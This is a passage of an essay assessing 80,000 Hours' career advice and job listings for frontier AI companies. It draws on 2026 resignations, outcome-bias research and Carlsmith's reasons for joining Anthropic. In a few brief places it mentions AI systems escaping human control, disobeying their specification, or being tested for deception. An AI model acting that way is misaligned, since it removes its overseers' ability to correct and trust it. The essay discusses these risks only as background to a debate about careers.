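| Google DeepMind | 3 (January 2026) | 28 | A neutral description and a link to the career review (January 2026) |

The warnings about Anthropic and OpenAI are far stronger than they were in August 2024, but the number of vacancies listed at the two companies has hardly changed. The number listed at Google DeepMind rose sharply in less than a year. The company may have been hiring more safety staff, or the job board may have become less selective, but the counts aren't enough to tell which.

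On its page about Anthropic, 80,000 Hours warns that the frontier companies are speeding towards AI that improves itself, and that people could rapidly lose control of it. It advises readers to take a safety role at one of these companies only if they have a confident case that it will improve safety more than their other options would, and have discussed that case with others, such as 80,000 Hours' advisers. This warning gives critics much of what they asked for in 2024, when Oliver Habryka wanted a blunt statement about the employer beside the vacancies. It is unclear when staff wrote it, and it may predate the resignations of autumn 2026.

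On the same page, 80,000 Hours says it is confident in recommending Anthropic jobs only in safety and security. If the staff are confident in those jobs, it is odd to require every applicant to make the case again. They may mean that the jobs are good for the right person, in which case the warning is more accurate than the statement of confidence. That statement also leaves out policy jobs, although the label above the vacancies includes them.

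80,000 Hours came closest to advising against an employer on its OpenAI page in March 2026. It cited concerns about the company's safety record, but said that safety and security work there could be extremely important if OpenAI built AGI within a decade. The page still listed 30 jobs. Those listings are consistent with the warning if "almost any roles" refers to everything OpenAI advertises, but a user could easily think the warning applied to the jobs listed below it. On its Google DeepMind page in January, 80,000 Hours gave no such warning and only mentioned considerations for and against working there.

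### Quitting, objecting and joining

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He had trained new models there and had previously worked at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). He thought that many people at OpenAI did not grasp the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff did but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to develop advanced AI first.

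Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged within days.

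Coxon had worked on capabilities, so his resignation has little bearing on the safety jobs that 80,000 Hours lists. Joe Benton's departure is more relevant. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he was joining METR, an independent group that assesses risks from AI systems. He thought that competition pushed every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that governments were unlikely to restrain these companies while outsiders could not see what the companies were doing.

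Benton's move to METR supports the career review's advice to consider alternatives, since the review lists METR as one. The move does not show that he should never have joined Anthropic, and he did not call his time there a mistake. His experience there may well make him better at assessing such companies, which is how 80,000 Hours hoped career capital would work.

On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) went further in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*. He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their aim of releasing the next model. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He also had an interest in what readers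 decided, because he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI designed to be safe, and told readers that it needed people like them.

That autumn, the hosts of 80,000 Hours' podcast also urged AI company staff to act, but did not tell all of them to leave. Wiblin wanted them to object "loudly and clearly" to bad behaviour, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thought this pressure worked partly because companies fear having trouble keeping and hiring the people they need. If he is right, a job board that sends them candidates also has some influence, which it could use by making its listings depend on how a company behaves. However, in the 2024 dispute, Ben Millwood had doubted that OpenAI would care if its jobs were not advertised.

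One of Wiblin's examples was a draft American law that Anthropic had privately promoted. It would have let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single court of an imminent danger, and the order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed part of the problem to communication, but Wiblin thought the disagreement was more fundamental and asked staff to tell the company that the proposal was bad. Someone who took a policy job at Anthropic through the job board might have to promote a law like this, so a policy against listing capabilities roles did not address Miller's complaint about lobbying, which deserved a separate answer.

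Wiblin also criticised OpenAI for dismissing three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings, for differing reasons that he found weak. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust but did not explain it. Wiblin directed his criticism at the companies, and neither his opening argument nor his account of Anthropic's bill revisits the jobs that 80,000 Hours had encouraged people to take there.

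Employees can also apply pressure together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argued that even an informal group could make demands, because a company would struggle to replace a dozen top researchers who threatened to walk out. The employees with the most bargaining power are therefore those whose work the company values most, and they are often in capabilities roles. The safety staff whom 80,000 Hours helps to recruit may need their support.

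Rodriguez, another host, asked listeners to apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She said Claire Zabel, who leads work on fast-moving AI scenarios at Coefficient Giving, thought most people should influence AI companies as employees or outside advocates, influence policy that can move fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving was one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. As examples of places to work, she named METR, the British government's AI Security Institute and several advocacy groups, but no frontier AI company.

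The first item on Zabel's list conflicts with the career review, in which 80,000 Hours still says that wanting to influence a company probably should not be a big reason to join it. The conflict is smaller for current employees, who no longer have to decide whether to join. Zabel thought that how they used their voice might matter more than anything else they did at the company.

Rodriguez also thought that people might have only a year left to make a difference. If switching takes three months, nine months remain, and each further month of delay removes about a ninth of the good a person could still do. On that timescale there is almost no reason to take a capabilities job now in order to do safety work later. Rodriguez did not draw this conclusion about the old advice, but she did take back her usual answer of "Yeah, maybe" to people who asked whether they should switch to AI safety.

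## Whether the lab advice was wrong when it was given

By late 2026, critics of 80,000 Hours could point to OpenAI's broken promise to its main safety team and to researchers leaving Anthropic with public warnings. None of this had happened when 80,000 Hours published its career review in June 2023. Advice can turn out badly even if it wasn't wrong when it was given, and people find it hard to judge the two separately.

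### How results colour judgments

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes five experiments on this problem. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

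Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the true effect was probably larger. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but good results had still raised their own ratings.

Students might have suspected that a doctor knew more than the description revealed, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. Forty people rated a man's decision to turn down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, their average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, the average was 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

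In the last experiment, 111 students on a course that Baron taught imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards. But when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three students became more willing and 12 became less willing.

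In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people, after publishing their analysis plan. Each person read only one ending. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the same decision by the patient scored 1.76 and 0.90. The study used only one scenario, and no group read it without an ending, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

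Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, which is good evidence of a bias. Many of the others may have believed that a decision that ends in death is a worse decision, in which case their ratings reflect a mistaken principle more than a failure to apply a sound one.

A reader who knows about OpenAI's exit agreements will therefore probably judge the 2023 review more harshly than they would have in 2023, even if they try to be fair.

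### When a bad result is evidence

The opposite mistake is to blame every bad result on bad luck. This excuse becomes less believable each time someone uses it. If an adviser makes ten unrelated decisions, each with a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that five or more go wrong is about 1 in 600. An adviser with that many failures should suspect that the 10% estimate was too low.

Baron and Hershey argued that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the person judging the decision does not know what the decision-maker knew, particularly if the decision-maker has a reason to hide that information. Results can also improve estimates of the odds in similar decisions later. In their experiments, they gave participants all the relevant information, so the first use did not apply.

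Outsiders judging 80,000 Hours don't know what its staff had heard privately about OpenAI. Suppose an outsider thinks the staff were equally likely to have checked the company carefully or carelessly, and that trouble follows 30% of careful checks and 60% of careless ones (all these figures are invented). Once trouble occurs, the outsider should raise the chance that the checks were careless from 50% to 67%. That is a reason to look more closely at the decision, but the public record and the text of the review are better evidence of how well the staff reasoned.

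### Ex ante mistakes on the mistakes page

80,000 Hours already applies this distinction to its own errors. It wrote that the Typeform data breach was not a mistake ex ante, but it judged a change to its homepage more severely. In April 2019 staff removed an appeal to join the newsletter from the homepage because they thought it mainly attracted people who were not very interested. Sign-ups fell by about 40%. Staff did not check how engaged the people who had joined through the appeal were until about eight months later, when they found that this group opened emails about as often as other subscribers. According to 80,000 Hours, its tech lead, Peter Hartree, concluded that he had made an "ex ante mistake" by not analysing the data properly before removing the appeal or soon afterwards.

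Both decisions had bad results, but staff had investigated the alternatives to Typeform and had not looked at newsletter data they already had. The lab advice can be judged by the same standard, which is what staff could easily have checked and whether they did.

Some entries leave the question open. In 2017, 80,000 Hours wrote that it was "not obvious" that failing to raise salaries earlier had been a mistake. Of the five people it had talked to in depth about a full-time job that year, four had worried about the pay until they heard about a recent raise. It had known of fewer such cases in earlier years, but several advisers had encouraged it to pay more. In 2020, some listeners found a private podcast feed and downloaded a rough cut that included material the guest had asked staff to remove. The hosting company had wrongly told staff that nobody could find the feed by searching. Staff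 were not sure what they should have done differently given what they knew, though they listed three possible mistakes, including trusting the company too readily.

The page also includes an error that may have done no harm. About 1,700 people received free books without the newsletter signup that was supposed to be required, and 80,000 Hours thought this might not have been a bad outcome. It is less careful to separate a decision from its result when it discusses its 2016 move to California, because it treats its later return to London as a sign that leaving may have been a mistake. But it adds that it should probably have given more weight to where senior staff wanted to live in the long term, which it could have done in 2016.

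### What was public by June 2023

The table separates what anyone could have known about OpenAI when 80,000 Hours published its review from what became public afterwards.

| Subject | Public before June 2023 | Public only later |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and control | March 2019: OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, created a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their money. July 2019: Microsoft invested $1 billion, and it announced billions more in January 2023 | November 2023: the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman and soon took him back |
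| Departures | From late 2020: Dario Amodei and other senior staff left, and they founded Anthropic in 2021 | Spring 2024: both leaders of the superalignment team resigned |
| Speed | November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google hurried to bring out a rival | May 2024: Helen Toner said the board had learned of the release on Twitter |
| Safety | March 2023: OpenAI published an account of GPT-4's risks, including tests by outsiders. May 2023: Altman signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | July 2023: OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to superalignment. 2024: insiders said the team never got close to that |
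| Exit terms | Nothing | May 2024: a reporter revealed the threat to former employees' shares |

Some of the facts in the right-hand column already existed in June 2023, but 80,000 Hours had little chance of finding them. OpenAI's exit agreement was secret, so even thorough interviews with former staff might have missed it. OpenAI promised the computing power a month after the review, and blaming 80,000 Hours for not foreseeing that OpenAI would break that promise would be outcome bias.

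In the review, 80,000 Hours also guessed that many of the top companies would lobby for measures that reduce existential risk. That guess looks worse now. In 2026 Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticised Anthropic for promoting a weak draft law instead. But the guess was reasonable at the time, because in May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models.

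The claim that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "reasonably inclined towards safety" is harder to assess. Elsewhere in the review, 80,000 Hours made the more modest claim that the three seemed to take existential risk more seriously than other companies. The public record partly supported that comparison. It offered less support for the idea that OpenAI was careful enough, because signing a statement requires little of a company, while OpenAI's investors and its lead over Google gave it strong reasons to hurry.

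The review's biggest weakness was that it left out important facts about OpenAI. 80,000 Hours told readers to form their own views about whether each company was a force for good. But even the May 2024 copy did not mention that OpenAI had changed its corporate structure and taken on investors who wanted a return, including Microsoft, or that a group of its senior staff had left to start a competitor, Anthropic. It wrote only in general terms about a "tightrope" between success and caution.

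Readers needed these facts to make the judgment that 80,000 Hours had asked them to make, even though the facts did not prove that OpenAI was unsafe. The departures had several possible explanations, since the people who left had said little about their reasons. One paragraph would have been enough to cover all this, and by the standard Hartree applied to the newsletter, leaving it out was an ex ante mistake. The May 2024 copy also omitted Altman's dismissal and return, which had been front-page news six months earlier.

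The reasoning also had a gap. 80,000 Hours wrote that many jobs at AI companies were likely to be among the world's most impactful, partly because the companies could be a huge force for good. But it also wrote that a careless company could be a huge danger, and by the same reasoning, many jobs at such a company were likely to be among the world's most harmful. Choosing between these conclusions requires evidence about how the companies behave, which 80,000 Hours said was hard to assess from outside.

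Staff also knew of specific objections to recommending capabilities work as a way to build career capital. Earlier in 2023 they had published the entry on the biology call, and in May Remmelt Ellen had written to them about non-safety jobs on the job board. These objections gave them good reason to find out what had happened to readers who had already taken such jobs. They do not show that the policy was wrong, since most contested decisions face objections.

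### What became of the people who took the jobs

80,000 Hours reported that it knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, and it counted 40 more in 2025 by the time of its review that year. Its headhunters had carried out 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference. The organisation also published a table of the employers that job board users had joined between 2018 and 2024.

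Knowing that somebody works at OpenAI is not enough to tell whether they test models for deception or make them cheaper to train. 80,000 Hours does not appear to have published how many people it helped into safety jobs at frontier AI companies, how many it helped into capabilities jobs, how many of the second group later moved to safety work, or how many of either group now regret their choice. It has written that some of the people it has advised work at "leading companies and nonprofits", without giving a breakdown. It may have more data than it has published, since detailed figures could identify individuals.

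Employers' opinions can't fill this gap. In the survey for its update on late 2025, 80,000 Hours found that the typical organisation rated the job board 8 out of 10 as a source of applicants. That shows the applicants were useful to employers, but an AI company that wanted to move faster would presumably also give a high score to a board that sent it fast engineers.

Individual stories are not much better evidence. 80,000 Hours added five people's career changes to its website between 2023 and mid-2025. Two of those people were Neel Nanda, who does safety research at Google DeepMind, and Ethan Perez, who does safety research at Anthropic. Their careers show that safety-minded people can do serious research inside these companies. But 80,000 Hours chose whom to feature, and people who regret a job are unlikely to volunteer for a profile about it. The public resignations of 2026 have the opposite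 bias, because contented employees rarely make the news.

A better study would not be difficult to design. Staff could ask everyone they know to have joined a frontier AI company what they worked on each year and what they would otherwise have done. Ajeya Cotra had already asked some people the second question in 2019, when she checked the impact figures.

### An invented example with 100 placements

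The missing figures matter because they could change whether the advice did more good than harm. Suppose that 80,000 Hours places 100 people at frontier AI companies. Each person in a safety role does one unit of good, and each person in a capabilities role does a fixed amount of harm. Both amounts already allow for what would have happened without the placement. All the numbers are invented, and the table gives the net effect in units of good:

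| People in safety roles | Harm of 0.1 per capabilities role | Harm of 0.5 | Harm of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +12 | −20 | −140 |
| 50 | +45 | +25 | −50 |
| 80 | +78 | +70 | +40 |

With 20 people in safety roles, the placements do net harm if each capabilities role does more than 0.25 units of harm. With 80, that threshold rises to 4 units. An organisation that is very unsure how harmful capabilities work is can therefore guard against doing net harm by placing nearly everyone in safety roles.

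This protection depends on the people in safety roles actually doing safety work. If half of the 80 safety roles were really capabilities roles, as some critics suspected of OpenAI's in 2024, the bottom right-hand figure would fall from +40 to −80. One unusually talented person can also outweigh the rest. With 80 people in safety roles and a harm of 0.5, the total would fall from +70 to about −30 if one of the other 20 became a top researcher and did 100 units of harm. An outstanding safety researcher could raise the total just as much.

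Career capital adds a further benefit. Suppose that 50 people take capabilities roles, and half of them later move to safety work and each do one unit of good there. If each capabilities role does 0.5 units of harm, these moves raise the total from +25 to +50. If each does 2 units of harm, the moves only reduce the loss from −50 to −25, and even if all 50 people moved, the total would be zero. In this example, a capabilities placement is worthwhile only if the person's chance of later doing a unit of good is greater than the harm done first. 80,000 Hours had not published an estimate of either number when it recommended such jobs.

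### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith made one of the best cases for safety-minded people working at a frontier AI company. In November 2025 he defended his decision to help write the specification for Claude's character. He gave some weight to the objection that the worst dangers come from AI systems that disobey their specification, so improving it would achieve little. But he thought a model could also cause a catastrophe while following badly chosen instructions, and that many cases would fall somewhere between obedience and defiance. He also thought the specification mattered for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

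He then considered whether Anthropic was good for the world. He thought it probably was, because a frontier company can study alarming behaviour in the most capable models, share the evidence and set standards for the industry. He believed these benefits outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he was less sure than he would have liked. A world without Anthropic seemed worse to him, but he noted that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any argument that relied on the company accepting crippling commercial losses for safety.

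The most important step in Carlsmith's argument was that an employee's effect can differ from the employer's. He accepted that, by default, people should expect to strengthen whatever their organisation does, so working at a harmful one is normally harmful. But he thought a person's own work could do enough good to outweigh this. He knew people working on AI safety at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thought they were right to be there.

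Some people who want to slow AI down think safety-minded people should pressure the companies from outside. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but argued that a slowdown mostly gives people more time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. He also thought companies could support restraint themselves, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger.

As precautions, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing specifically about his work there, planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and published a list of his disagreements with the company. He thought this technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and he wrote that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

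One commenter wrote that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and thought he should lobby for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently, which is a fairer description, since he answered most of them one by one. His weakest answer was to the worry that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent. He thought this was a real problem and accepted that he was making it worse, but said his particular opportunity was better there than elsewhere.

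Carlsmith wrote with knowledge that nobody had in 2023, but his distinction between the employee's effect and the employer's could have been made then. It supports the 2023 advice on safety jobs, even at a company whose overall effect was uncertain. It gives much less support to the advice on capabilities jobs. Carlsmith expected to learn a great deal at Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours had promised its readers they would, but he would learn while doing work he thought useful in itself. He also had a long public record of his own views on AI and had negotiated his freedom to write before he started. A new graduate applying for an ordinary engineering job usually has neither advantage.

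### The case against the advice

The best case against the 2023 advice relies only on what 80,000 Hours believed at the time. It thought broadly advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful, and it could not say which companies were a force for good. If employees normally strengthen whatever their company does, as Carlsmith accepted, then an ordinary capabilities job would most likely do harm. 80,000 Hours thought this harm would be small for junior staff and that the skills they gained would make up for it. But the harm was fairly predictable, whereas the benefit depended on people later leaving well-paid jobs for work many had not yet tried.

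An adviser also needs better evidence than someone choosing for themselves. Carlsmith knew his own plans and could leave if they went wrong, but 80,000 Hours was advising strangers whose later choices it could not track, and it might never hear from those who drifted away from safety. The job board's manager accepted a version of this point in 2025, when he refused to suggest net harmful roles to strangers. His objection did not depend on anything OpenAI had done since 2023.

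Defenders can answer that 80,000 Hours never recommended these jobs to everyone. It warned about social pressure, told readers to be ready to leave and offered free advice to people who were unsure. In 2023 there were also fewer good places outside the companies to learn how the most capable models worked, so a strict rule against these jobs might have left the field with fewer people who understood them. These are good reasons to discuss a capabilities job with a particular person on an advising call, but weaker reasons to list IT support and product engineering jobs at OpenAI on a public job board, where users could apply without reading any of the warnings.

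Listing only safety and security jobs would have been a precaution with little downside. In the invented example with 50 people in each kind of role, dropping the capabilities placements leaves a total of +50, however harmful those roles are. Listing both kinds of job would have been better only if enough of the people in capabilities roles had later moved into safety work to outweigh the harm the group did first. In 2022, when 80,000 Hours was already listing capabilities jobs for their career capital, it could have begun collecting evidence on whether this was happening.
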